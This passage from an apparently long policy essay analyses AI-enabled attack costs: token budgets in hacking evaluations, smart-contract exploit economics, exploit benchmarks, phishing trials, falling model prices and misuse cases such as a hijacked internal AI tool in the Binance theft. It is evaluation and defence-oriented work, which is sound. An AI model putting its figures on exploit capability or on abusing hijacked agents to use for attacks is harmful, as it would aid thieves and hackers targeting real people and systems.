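| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The gains on software were small mostly because the budgets were already large. On the same two benchmarks, AISI reports that performance improved by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly between models.

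HealthBench is the real exception, because every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens and 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a model can search, use tools and check its own work. An agent that tries an exploit gets immediate feedback on whether it worked, but a model giving medical advice has nothing to test the advice against. Feedback also mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they weren't.

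If biology resembles medicine in this respect, longer runs would do little to improve a model's laboratory advice. One medical benchmark is weak evidence for that, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that different software around the model, or a different grading method, might have shown larger gains.

In the last column, making ten separate attempts raised the share of medical questions with at least one above-average answer from 50% to 78%. The extra computing produced better answers, but also worse ones that a novice might not recognise as worse.

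Splitting the budget across several attempts helped much less on mathematics and software, where each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. It also helped newer models less than older ones. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) argues more broadly that using more tokens brings diminishing returns. It averages the published scores of the ten best models at each level of token use and finds that scores levelled off in every half-year period. But the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, so a plateau found with last year's models is a poor reason to cap the token budget in this year's tests. The analysis compares different models at different budgets, which is weaker evidence than running one model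 for longer, and most of its benchmarks are question sets rather than long agent tasks.

On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with a tenth of the computing power needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that larger models reached with about 111,000. An attacker limited to a weaker model can therefore partly make up for it by using more tokens, about 14 times as many in this case, until the weaker model's scores level off.

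### What newer models gain

A new model might solve tasks that the previous generation couldn't (reach), solve the same tasks more often (reliability), or solve them with fewer tokens (efficiency). McFadyen and colleagues separated these three kinds of progress on six benchmarks, including AISI's hacking tasks. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its five runs solved it, so a single lucky run wasn't enough.

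Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks, were more reliable on five, and used significantly fewer tokens on four. McFadyen and colleagues therefore credit progress mainly to reach and reliability. Many of the gains were on tasks that earlier models couldn't do at any tested budget, so an evaluator who looked only for falling token use on tasks that earlier models could already do would have missed much of the progress.

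In hacking, however, efficiency improved considerably, and more than on any other benchmark. Results from more recent models also suggest efficiency gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's successful runs would cost substantially less than those of GPT-5.6 Sol even at the same price per token. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in about a third of the time that GPT-6 Astra needed. McFadyen and colleagues studied models only up to April 2026, so their conclusion may not hold for the latest generation.

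AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection of tasks. An attacker can go back to an older model that is better at a particular job, so to rule out an attack, evaluators have to test the older models that are still available as well as the latest one.

### Putting a budget into the rules

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Noam Brown argued that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. Brown proposed that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute, and that companies update their preparedness frameworks to allow for realistic high spending. The most direct way to do this is to write a budget into each capability threshold, as Anterola and colleagues did when they set 100 million tokens for TLO. Otherwise, a company can stay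 below the threshold by ending its tests early.

What counts as a realistic budget depends on the attacker. On RAND's scale, an amateur has up to $1,000, which would buy 11 full runs of TLO at $85 each. AISI's usual ten attempts therefore roughly match an amateur's budget, assuming that the amateur could set up the agent and get past the model's safeguards. A criminal group with $1 million could pay for more than 11,000 runs. McFadyen and colleagues similarly distinguish the low end of the curve, which shows how accessible an attack is, from the high end, which shows what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Readers need the published curve to see both, because a result at a single budget shows only one.

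Even with large budgets, the fees for running the model in hacking evaluations are still modest. AISI has 96 short hacking tasks, and five attempts at each would cost about $4,800 at the average of $10 an attempt. Ten runs of TLO would cost about $850, a tiny fraction of what the laboratory trial of novices cost. Building the tests is a bigger burden. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the models beat it the first time AISI used it. A run that lasts two days is also awkward to repeat in the last week before a release.

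The objection becomes much stronger when an evaluator wants to rule out an ability even for a rich attacker. Success grows with the logarithm of spending, so each further gain of the same size costs as much as all the earlier gains combined, and testing has to stop somewhere. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for this purpose. It would raise the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks, and only then treat a failure as a sign that the model lacks the ability.

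Deciding when a curve has gone flat is itself a matter of convention. McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget and calculate

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

which is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak when *g* is below 1. By this standard, all ten models tested on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The rule is strict, though. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes out of 355 runs are enough to count as improvement.

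A curve can also flatten for different reasons. Two of the five models tested on TLO had levelled off by 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve is reassuring only in the first case, and only for that model with the same software around it.

Evaluators could save money by predicting the results of long runs from short ones, which AISI is also working on. This is plausible for a large collection of tasks, because performance rises steadily with the logarithm of tokens. It works badly for a single attack scored as a success or a failure, because every run of TLO below 30 million tokens would have shown zero completions. The number of steps completed does rise at smaller budgets, so evaluators can extrapolate from it if the range records partial progress.

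## What do attacks cost, and how fast are costs falling?

Evaluators need to know what attacks cost to set a realistic budget for an attacker, and the figures have to stay accurate long enough to act on. In hacking evaluations, they can add up the fees for running a model but usually can't tell whether the attack would have made a profit, because the data in a test network are worthless. Theft from smart contracts is an exception, because researchers can also measure the value of what is stolen.

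### Programs that hold money

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. It can hold money and carry out trades and loans without an employee approving each payment. Xiao, Killian and colleagues studied smart contracts in a project for two research training programmes, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program.

Flaws in smart contracts are easier to price than flaws in ordinary software, because they often let a thief take money directly. In November 2025, a thief used a rounding error in the trading service Balancer to take more than $120 million. With ordinary software, an analyst has to guess who uses it and what an intruder would do next. Smart contracts' code and balances are also public, so researchers can copy a blockchain onto a private machine, let a model attack the copy and count how much it takes.

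Xiao and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together exploited 207 of them, taking $550.1 million in simulated money. Nobody can calculate a profit from that figure, because every contract in the benchmark has a known flaw, and a real thief would also have to pay to search contracts without flaws.

To include that cost, the researchers ran a search of their own in October 2025. They started with 9.4 million recent contracts on one blockchain and applied simple filters, such as recent trading, published code and at least $1,000 in tradable funds. That left 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, and GPT-5 examined each of them once, in simulation:

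| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Whole scan | $3,476 |
| Average run | $1.22 |
| New flaws found | 2 |
| Cost per flaw | $1,738 |
| Revenue per flaw | $1,847 |
| Profit per flaw | $109 |

The profit is small, but it shows that a publicly available model could find and exploit new flaws for less than they were worth. This result rests on only two finds in 2,849 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the cost per flaw is wide, from about $480 to $14,000.

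Revenue also depends heavily on timing. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500 when the researchers ran the scan, but it would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take.

### Why $1,738 is both too low and too high

The figure covers only the fees for running GPT-5, not the work of building the agent, choosing the contracts and checking the results. The scan's total profit of $218 would pay for less than four hours of that work at $60 an hour.

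The simulation also made theft easier than it would be in practice. Each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, whereas a real thief would have to own or borrow whatever an exploit required. A thief would also have to hide the proceeds and avoid arrest, and someone else might reach the money first. Four days after the agents found the smaller flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous hacker rescued the money exposed by the larger flaw and returned it to its owners.

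However, $1,738 per flaw may be an overestimate for an attacker who already has the tools. Xiao and colleagues call their costs a rough upper bound, because nearly all the money went on searching contracts in which the agent found nothing. If a cheap check had let an attacker skip four-fifths of the contracts without missing either flaw, each flaw would have cost about $350. A better model might also have found flaws that GPT-5 missed, at little extra cost.

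The cost of the scan is therefore a rough estimate of what an established thief would pay to find one more flaw. It excludes the preparation that a beginner would have to pay for first.

At $1.22 a run, with two flaws found in 2,849 runs, a search is profitable only if the average flaw yields more than $1,738. If a run cost a tenth as much, $174 would be enough, and it would be profitable to search many contracts that were too small to be worth searching in 2025. Defenders have an advantage because a developer needs to check only one contract, at the same $1.22 a run.

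### Tokens, prices and success rates

Three things determine the expected cost per success, and evaluators can measure them separately:

cost per success = (tokens per attempt × price per token) / success rate

Suppose a new model uses half as many tokens as the old one, costs a third as much per token and succeeds twice as often. The new cost per success, as a share of the old one, is

1/2 × 1/3 ÷ 2 = 1/12

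A flaw that cost $1,738 would then cost about $145. On a logarithmic scale, the lower price accounts for 44% of the fall, and the other two changes account for 28% each.

Evaluators can look up a new price, but they have to do new runs to find out how many tokens a model needs or how often it succeeds.

For tokens, Xiao and colleagues compared four generations of Claude models, released over about six months. The median number of tokens in a successful exploit fell by 70.2%, from which they conclude that the same budget would buy 3.4 times as many successes. (The caption to one of their charts gives a fall of 65.8%, which would mean 2.9 times as many.)

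That conclusion holds only if failed runs got shorter too. In the scan, 2,847 of the 2,849 runs found nothing. A model that used a third of the tokens on successful runs but just as many on failed ones would save this attacker almost no money.

The number of tokens a task takes and the price per token can also move in opposite directions, so the total cost can fall even as token prices rise. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives an example from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Token use fell more than eightfold, but the total cost fell only about threefold because each token cost nearly three times as much.

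### The price of a fixed level of ability

Nobody has a long record of what it costs to complete the same cyberattack with successive models. The best substitute is research on ordinary benchmarks, where estimates of how fast costs are falling differ widely.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price for a given score falls by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the best-value models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Both studies count the number of tokens a model uses as well as the price per token, so multiplying either result by a separate fall in token use would count the same saving twice.

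Economists who build price indices find slower declines. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, use data from a large online marketplace for models and estimate that prices, adjusted for ability, fall by about 70% a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the adjusted price per token falls by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%, and finds no fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also could not establish that the price per completed task fell, although the data covered few of the best-value models.

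| Estimate | What it follows | Fall in a year | A $1,000 bill one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 13-fold | $77 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark score with the best-value models | 5- to 10-fold | $100 to $200 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Marketplace prices, adjusted for ability | About 70% | $300 |
| Zhu | Posted price per token, adjusted for ability | About 40% | $600 |

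The first two estimates are probably closer to what an attacker would experience, because an attacker can choose the cheapest model that works, while a price index averages over models of every quality. But the cheapest model that does well on a benchmark may not work for an attack, and none of the benchmarks in the table tests hacking. Companies often train small models to imitate the answers of large ones, and Epoch AI warns that such models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

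An attacker also has to switch models to get most of the savings. Zhu and the marketplace study both find that the price of a given level of capability falls because new models are better at similar prices, while existing models rarely get cheaper. In the marketplace data, companies changed the price of a model with private weights in fewer than 5% of months. An evaluator who only rechecks the price of last year's model will therefore miss most of the decline. To measure it, the evaluator has to repeat the attack with the cheapest recent models that might succeed.

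Prices fall fastest for new abilities. Roodman and Bye find that the price of reaching a given score falls 66% a quarter soon after any model first reaches it, and 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else offers. If hacking follows the same pattern, an attack that costs $1,000 when a model first completes it will cost about $340 three months later. Cost estimates would then go out of date fastest when developers are deciding what to do about a new ability.

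Part of the decline is independent of what companies choose to charge. Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which many firms compete to run, to separate technical progress from thinner profit margins. They estimate that better algorithms alone cut costs about threefold a year. AI chip performance per dollar has also grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Together, these gains would cut costs about 4.5-fold a year for someone who runs an open-weight model on rented chips.

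The most advanced uses, however, are getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the leading models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. Price trends also can't cover an attack that earlier models couldn't complete, because it had no price until a new model made it possible.

### Simulated revenue that doubles every three weeks

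The most dramatic trend in this area is in revenue rather than cost. Xiao and colleagues measured how much models could take, in simulation, from contracts that thieves exploited after the models' training data ended. The best models' takings rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million over the previous year, doubling every 1.3 months.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated the result in May, using 12 exploits reported since the start of the year. Claude Mythos Preview got $35 million from them, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Revenue had doubled about every three weeks (0.7 months) since the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

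Counting dollars can reveal differences that a success rate misses. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one flaw in the 2025 set, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it found many more places where the same flaw applied.

But a total over 12 contracts depends on very few of them. In the 2025 set, two flaws accounted for 92% of the money. In the 2026 set, Mythos Preview was ahead largely because it was the only model to exploit every contract. No other model exploited one of the contracts in eight attempts, and only one other model exploited another. If thieves had chosen slightly different targets in early 2026, the doubling time could have been quite different.

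The trend also can't last, because doubling every 0.7 months means growing about 145,000-fold in a year, which would bring the amount stolen from these 12 contracts to $5 trillion. Mythos Preview has already exploited all 12, so a better model could gain only by taking more from each. The doubling time measures growth in how much models can steal from known targets. It doesn't show how much cheaper theft has become, because neither version of the benchmark includes the cost of finding vulnerable contracts.

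### Measuring the skill that a model supplies

Revenue is also a poor measure of skill. Xiao and colleagues found that an exploit's revenue depended mainly on how much money the contract held and had no meaningful correlation with the exploit's complexity. Two newer benchmarks measure skill more directly, by testing whether models can write exploits for flaws that software makers have already fixed. Cheng and colleagues ran Anthropic's models on both benchmarks, working with the researchers who developed them.

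ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives both the flawed version and the fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. A computer then checks for 16 separate abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. Older tests often stopped at triggering the flaw, which shows that it exists but not that anyone could do harm with it.

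Every model in the test could trigger flaws. Mythos Preview also gained full control of V8 in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so with the same software around it. Publicly known exploits for one of the flaws worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that was nearly deterministic, which matters to an attacker who has only one chance at a target.

ExploitGym, a university-led collaboration, is broader. It has 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and many open-source projects, and gives the model two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%), and succeeded in 226 if exploits of other flaws also count. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the intended flaw in 15 cases (under 2%).

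A tenfold rise in the success rate can outweigh a much higher price per run. Even if a Mythos Preview run had cost five times as much as an Opus 4.6 run, each success would have cost about half as much.

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this strength to spread within 6 to 12 months, and concluded that writing exploits would require much less expertise as they did. The benchmarks support part of that conclusion, because a model that writes the exploit replaces one of the scarcest skills in hacking. But in both tests the model started with a known flaw and a working set-up, and neither test included novices. The main ExploitGym results also come from runs with some standard defences switched off.

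Later evidence suggests the forecast was roughly right about timing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An amateur on RAND's scale could afford that, but would still need to know how to set up the work.

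### Against the price of human labour

The cost of running an AI attack is easier to judge beside the cost of hiring a person to do the same work. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten penetration testers and several AI agents search a university network of about 8,000 machines for flaws. Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. ARTEMIS, an agent system the researchers built, found nine real flaws and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. One version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional.

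An agent and a person get through different amounts of work in an hour, so their hourly rates alone don't show which finds flaws at a lower cost. About 18% of ARTEMIS's reports were wrong, a higher rate than the professionals', and somebody has to spend time checking the reports. The agent also struggled with programs with graphical interfaces. Most of the other agents did worse than most of the professionals, so the low price depended partly on tools that skilled people had built.

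Comparing costs over time is harder when models take on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and “larger tasks use more compute”* separates two reasons AI bills can rise. Models may take on work that would also cost more to give to a person, or they may use more compute relative to the human cost of the same work. A model becomes worse value for an attacker only in the second case.

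AISI's cyber range The Last Ones is a large task, but a full run by a model costs only about $85. An expert would take 20 hours, which would cost $1,200 at $60 an hour. Even if the expert always succeeded, the model would cost less per success as long as it succeeded in more than about 7% of its runs.

The gap is widest for work that nobody would pay a person to do. Running GPT-5 on each smart contract cost $1.22, which would buy 73 seconds of a tester's time at $60 an hour. If a person needed half an hour per contract, examining all 2,849 would cost about $85,000. The flaws were worth $3,694, so this search was worthwhile only with the model.

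These comparisons use legal wages, which may be higher or lower than what a criminal would have to pay.

### When a person has to check the output

In propaganda and fraud, the cost of a person's time can matter much more than the cost of tokens. Musser (2023) modelled this in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. A propagandist can pay people to write posts, or pay them to read what a model writes and discard whatever is unusable. If a draft costs *c* to generate, a reviewer earns *w* an hour and takes *r* hours to check it, and a share *p* of drafts is usable, then

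cost per usable post = (c + w × r) / p

Suppose a person earning $20 an hour takes 12 minutes to write a post and 3 minutes to check one, and that a draft costs one cent to generate. These wages and times are invented. A post written by a person costs $4.00, and the model gives these results:

| Usable drafts | Cost per usable post | Cost if tokens were free |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $4.04 | $4.00 |
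| 50% | $2.02 | $2.00 |
| 90% | $1.12 | $1.11 |

Musser reached similar conclusions with more careful assumptions. A model would save money as long as about a quarter of its text was usable, and a highly reliable one could cut costs by up to 70%.

A 13-fold fall in token prices would hardly affect this propagandist because, as the last column shows, nearly all the money goes to the reviewer. Costs fall substantially only if reviewing gets faster, more of the drafts are usable, or the propagandist stops reviewing. Stopping saves the most, cutting the cost per usable post from $1.12 to about one cent when 90% of drafts are usable.

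Whether attackers need a person to review AI-written messages depends on how much a bad message hurts them. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested this for fraud in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* by emailing 101 volunteers and recording how many clicked on a link. The click rate for personalised emails was 54% when a model researched and wrote them alone, 56% when a person helped the model, and 54% when human experts wrote them, compared with 12% for ordinary junk emails. The trial was too small to rule out that the person's help made a sizeable difference, but the model alone clearly did much better than junk email. The researchers estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for attackers who target large numbers of people.

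However, a click is only the start of a fraud. The criminal still has to keep up the deception, receive the money and move it somewhere safe. A propagandist who doesn't check posts for obvious mistakes may lose accounts that took months to build. Cost models for these harms therefore need data on how much human time each stage still takes, which token prices don't measure.

### How long a cost estimate lasts

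How often evaluators need new figures depends on how large an error they can tolerate. If costs fall by a factor of *g* each year, they will have fallen by a factor of *k* after

12 × log(k) / log(g) months

The published rates give very different answers:

| Fall in a year | Months until costs halve | Months until they reach a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 3 | 11 |
| 5- to 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 4 to 5 | 12 to 17 |
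| 70% (Zhang and colleagues) | 7 | 23 |
| 40% (Zhu) | 16 | 54 |

If an attack costs $10,000 today, an amateur who can spend $1,000 could afford it in 11 months at the fastest rate of decline and in four and a half years at the slowest. Until someone measures the decline for real hacking tasks, it would be prudent to plan for the faster rates and measure costs again about every three months. Even that may be too slow for an attack that a model has only just become able to complete, because its cost could halve in two months.

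Other measures of hacking ability suggest a similar rate of improvement. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research group, found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A year-old cost estimate would describe models that could handle tasks only about a quarter as long as current models can.

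Evaluators can update prices on the day they change and rerun only a small, fixed set of attacks whenever a company releases a much stronger or cheaper model. Releases of open-weight models deserve particular attention. AISI treats the gap between private and open models as preparation time for defenders, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that this gap has shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. The cost of an attack with a private model in January is therefore a reasonable first guess at its cost by summer with an open-weight model, which no company can monitor or withdraw.

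Cost estimates stay accurate longer when model fees are a small part of the total. For a propagandist who pays reviewers, or an attacker who needs a laboratory, costs will change only as fast as wages and equipment prices. The value of a target can change faster than any of these. The value of exploiting a flaw in one smart contract fell by more than 80% between June and October 2025.

A developer who uses a cost estimate to decide whether to publish weights needs to leave a margin for later price cuts. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 now and the developer wants the cost to stay above $1,000. The cost would fall to $1,000 in less than two years at the fastest of these rates and in nine years at the slowest.

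## Do lower costs bring more attackers?

An economist would describe how strongly attackers respond to lower costs with an elasticity, *e*. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of *k*, the number of attempts grows by a factor of

k^e

If costs fall tenfold, the number of attempts stays the same when the elasticity *e* is 0, roughly triples when *e* is 0.5, and rises tenfold when *e* is 1. Nobody has measured *e* for attacks that use AI. Anterola and colleagues assumed in their estimate of expected harm that AI adds at most 20% to the number of attempts. If AI had cut costs tenfold, a 20% increase would correspond to an *e* of about 0.08.

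### Many people with a little skill

Far more people have a little money or skill than have a lot, so a small fall in what an attack requires can bring it within reach of many. In this invented population, each level of skill has ten times as many people as the one above it, and one person in a thousand would attack if able:

| Least skill needed | People able to attack | Able and willing |
|---|---|---|
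| Leading expert | 1,000 | 1 |
| Specialist | 11,000 | 11 |
| Graduate | 111,000 | 111 |
| Hobbyist | 1.1 million | 1,111 |
| Beginner | 11.1 million | 11,111 |

A model that lets graduates do what only specialists could do before raises the number of potential attackers from 11 to 111.

The argument holds even if malice is very rare. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass deaths, there would be about a 1 in 90 chance that any of the 11,000 specialists and experts did, but about 11 people in the whole population would. *Dark Speculation* (2025), drawing on the writer Holden Karnofsky, describes this concern about biological weapons. Very few people both know how to make such a weapon and want to use one, but AI could give the skills to those who want to use one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argued that AI assistants could increase the number of people with the necessary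 skills, and therefore the risk, by orders of magnitude.

### What else an attacker needs

Risk rises that steeply only if newcomers are as willing, well supplied and competent as the people who could already attack. Suppose the attack also requires materials or access that most people lack:

| Least skill needed | Attackers if 1 in 10 people have access at every level | Attackers if only specialists and experts have access |
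|---|---|---|
| Leading expert | 0.1 | 1 |
| Specialist | 1.1 | 11 |
| Graduate | 11 | 11 |
| Hobbyist | 111 | 11 |
| Beginner | 1,111 | 11 |

If access is equally scarce at every skill level, there are fewer attackers, but each fall in the required skill still multiplies their number by about ten. If newcomers have no access, the number stays at 11 however easy the rest of the attack becomes. Other barriers therefore weaken the population argument only if they hold back newcomers more than experts.

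In ordinary crime, many of the people who intend to attack may already have the skill, because people who want to make a living from hacking have a reason to learn it. If half of the people who would ever attack can already do so, removing the skill requirement completely can at most double the number of attackers.

People who can't learn a skill can often hire someone who has it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites and switched political sides to suit its customers. But criminal suppliers can also cheat their customers. Another group in the report advertised discounted access to Claude, but gave its customers a different model and stole their login details.

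Fear of capture can also cancel the effect of a lower price. A thief who cares only about money will attack if

P × G > c + q × L

where *P* is the chance of success, *G* the gain, *c* the cost of an attempt, *q* the chance of capture and *L* the loss that capture would bring. Suppose a theft worth $5,000 succeeds 10% of the time, so that an attempt brings in $500 on average, and the thief would pay $100,000 to avoid prison. AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $1,000 to $100. If the chance of capture is 0.1%, the total cost falls from $1,100 to $200 and the theft becomes worthwhile. If it is 1%, the total cost falls only to $1,100 and the thief stays at home. The calculation doesn't apply to a terrorist who expects to die, or to a hacker whose government offers protection.

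AI also reduces the time and effort defenders need. CSIS reports that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, found 18 unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. But a patch protects only those who install it, and attackers also automate their work. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its tools and rebuilt any that were detected.

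In biology, the most important defences may be controls on materials, which don't get stronger as AI gets cheaper. CSIS notes that the American government published a framework in 2023 for screening synthetic DNA orders, and that an update due in August 2025 remains unfinished.

### What AI added in reported cases

Anthropic's report gives unusually detailed accounts of what attackers did with its models. Anthropic warns that these cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse.

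| Attackers | What they could already do | What the model added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Ran state-level spying operations | Automated most of the work | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal collective | Belonged to a group known for large data thefts | Did nearly all the work in one theft | Data stolen from about 200 customers of one software company |
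| Chinese-speaking group that included two computing students | One student had worked as an intern at a security company | Searched for software flaws around the clock | About 50 organisations targeted |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Had broken into hotel-booking and financial companies | Repeated one attack against many targets | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| Lone French-speaking political hacker | Unknown | Wrote an exploit and managed several agents | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
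| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Had rocket hardware and expertise | Replaced software engineers | A test firing that appears to have failed |
| Researchers working on viruses and toxins | Were working scientists | Ranged from clerical help to drafting a whole grant application | Research with both medical and harmful uses |

Six of the seven already had relevant training, equipment or experience, and the model mostly let them do more of what they were already doing. Lower costs can therefore increase attempts without bringing in new attackers. Anthropic similarly argues that automation cuts an attacker's costs but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so targets that previously weren't worth the effort become worth attacking.

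The lone hacker is the best evidence that AI also helps newcomers carry out attacks. The hacker broke into political parties, media organisations and their suppliers, then built a site where visitors could search tens of millions of stolen records for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic judges that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. But nobody knows what the hacker could do before, so nobody can say how much of the skill came from the model.

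The campaign also ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, who paid for the computing. The ShinyHunters affiliates used stolen keys too. A cut in a model's official price changes very little for such attackers.

A model can also supply labour to someone who already has authority. Anthropic reports that a single subscriber, probably a consultant, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a system that would let Mali's intelligence service monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The state already had access to the phone networks but had apparently lacked enough engineers to build the system.

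Cheaply produced propaganda often reached few people. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the ones Anthropic identified drew little response. The campaigns with the widest genuine reach used state radio and television, which a model can't provide.

None of the five biological cases involved a novice, and Anthropic does not allege that the scientists intended harm. In one case, a researcher used two of Anthropic's weaker models to plan bird flu experiments, and the company judged the models' help to be mainly clerical. These cases show that trained people with laboratory access want help from AI.

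Terrorist groups have adopted AI as well. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria, who said they began using AI years ago. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the study included 57 interviews with 27 people and found that both main factions used AI in planning, security, weapons work and reviews of past missions. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that the factions had set up dedicated units and training. These fighters were already at war, so the study is evidence that AI helps committed groups, but it doesn't show that AI creates new ones.

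Other terrorism forecasts also put less weight on new attackers. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers how wars outside the great powers could spread AI capabilities to terrorists. It predicts a higher success rate for catastrophic attacks with more confidence than it predicts an increase in attempts.

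### The Binance theft

Cheaper AI contributed little to the largest theft of 2026, in which hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. Binance blames North Korea, which denies responsibility. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that the campaign began in June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. The hackers also used fake job interviews, and later took over one of Binance's internal AI tools.

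In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said that the only new part of the attack was using the victim's own AI. The hijacked tool helped the attackers reach two more engineers' computers. The other steps relied on old methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused passwords, and Segal said that "none of it required a model". This suggests that the hackers could have carried out most of the theft before such models existed, although a model could still have written the recruiter's messages or saved them weeks of work.

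The cost of an attempt can hardly have mattered to the North Korean attackers. Binance says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. If all 58 attempts had cost $1 million each, the one success would still have repaid the total more than a hundred times over. Cheaper AI would not have changed whether the thefts were worth attempting, though it might have let the same staff make more attempts.

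The theft also shows why the number of attackers is a poor measure of harm. Anterola and colleagues assume a loss of $10,000 per phishing victim, so it would take 630,000 successful phishing attacks to do as much damage as the theft. The number of newcomers could grow greatly and they could still account for a small share of the losses.

### A rich group that failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted to kill large numbers of people and had far more money than most people with that aim. By the early 1990s it also had thousands of followers, its own laboratories and a trained virologist leading its biological work. It tried several times to spread biological agents, but investigators know of no one harmed by these attempts. Geneticists later found that bacteria it had released in Tokyo in 1993 matched a strain used in animal vaccines, which posed little danger to people.

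The cult seems to have failed because it lacked practical biological skill, including the ability to obtain a dangerous agent and to tell whether it worked. Its money and staff weren't enough to make up for this. An evaluator who had set an actor threshold from the cult's budget and qualifications alone would have expected it to succeed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that groups like Aum Shinrikyo could cause far more devastation with AI. This is plausible because Aum lacked expertise, among other things, and an expert adviser might have noticed that its biological agents were harmless. But a model would have had to identify the problem from the cult's own descriptions, and the cult would still have needed dangerous material and enough tacit knowledge to use it.

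Aum also made chemical weapons, and after this failure it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. A group determined to kill can switch to whichever method it can manage. If AI makes one method easier, some attackers will use it instead of another, so a rise in one kind of attack can overstate the rise in total harm.

### Why threat reports can't settle the question

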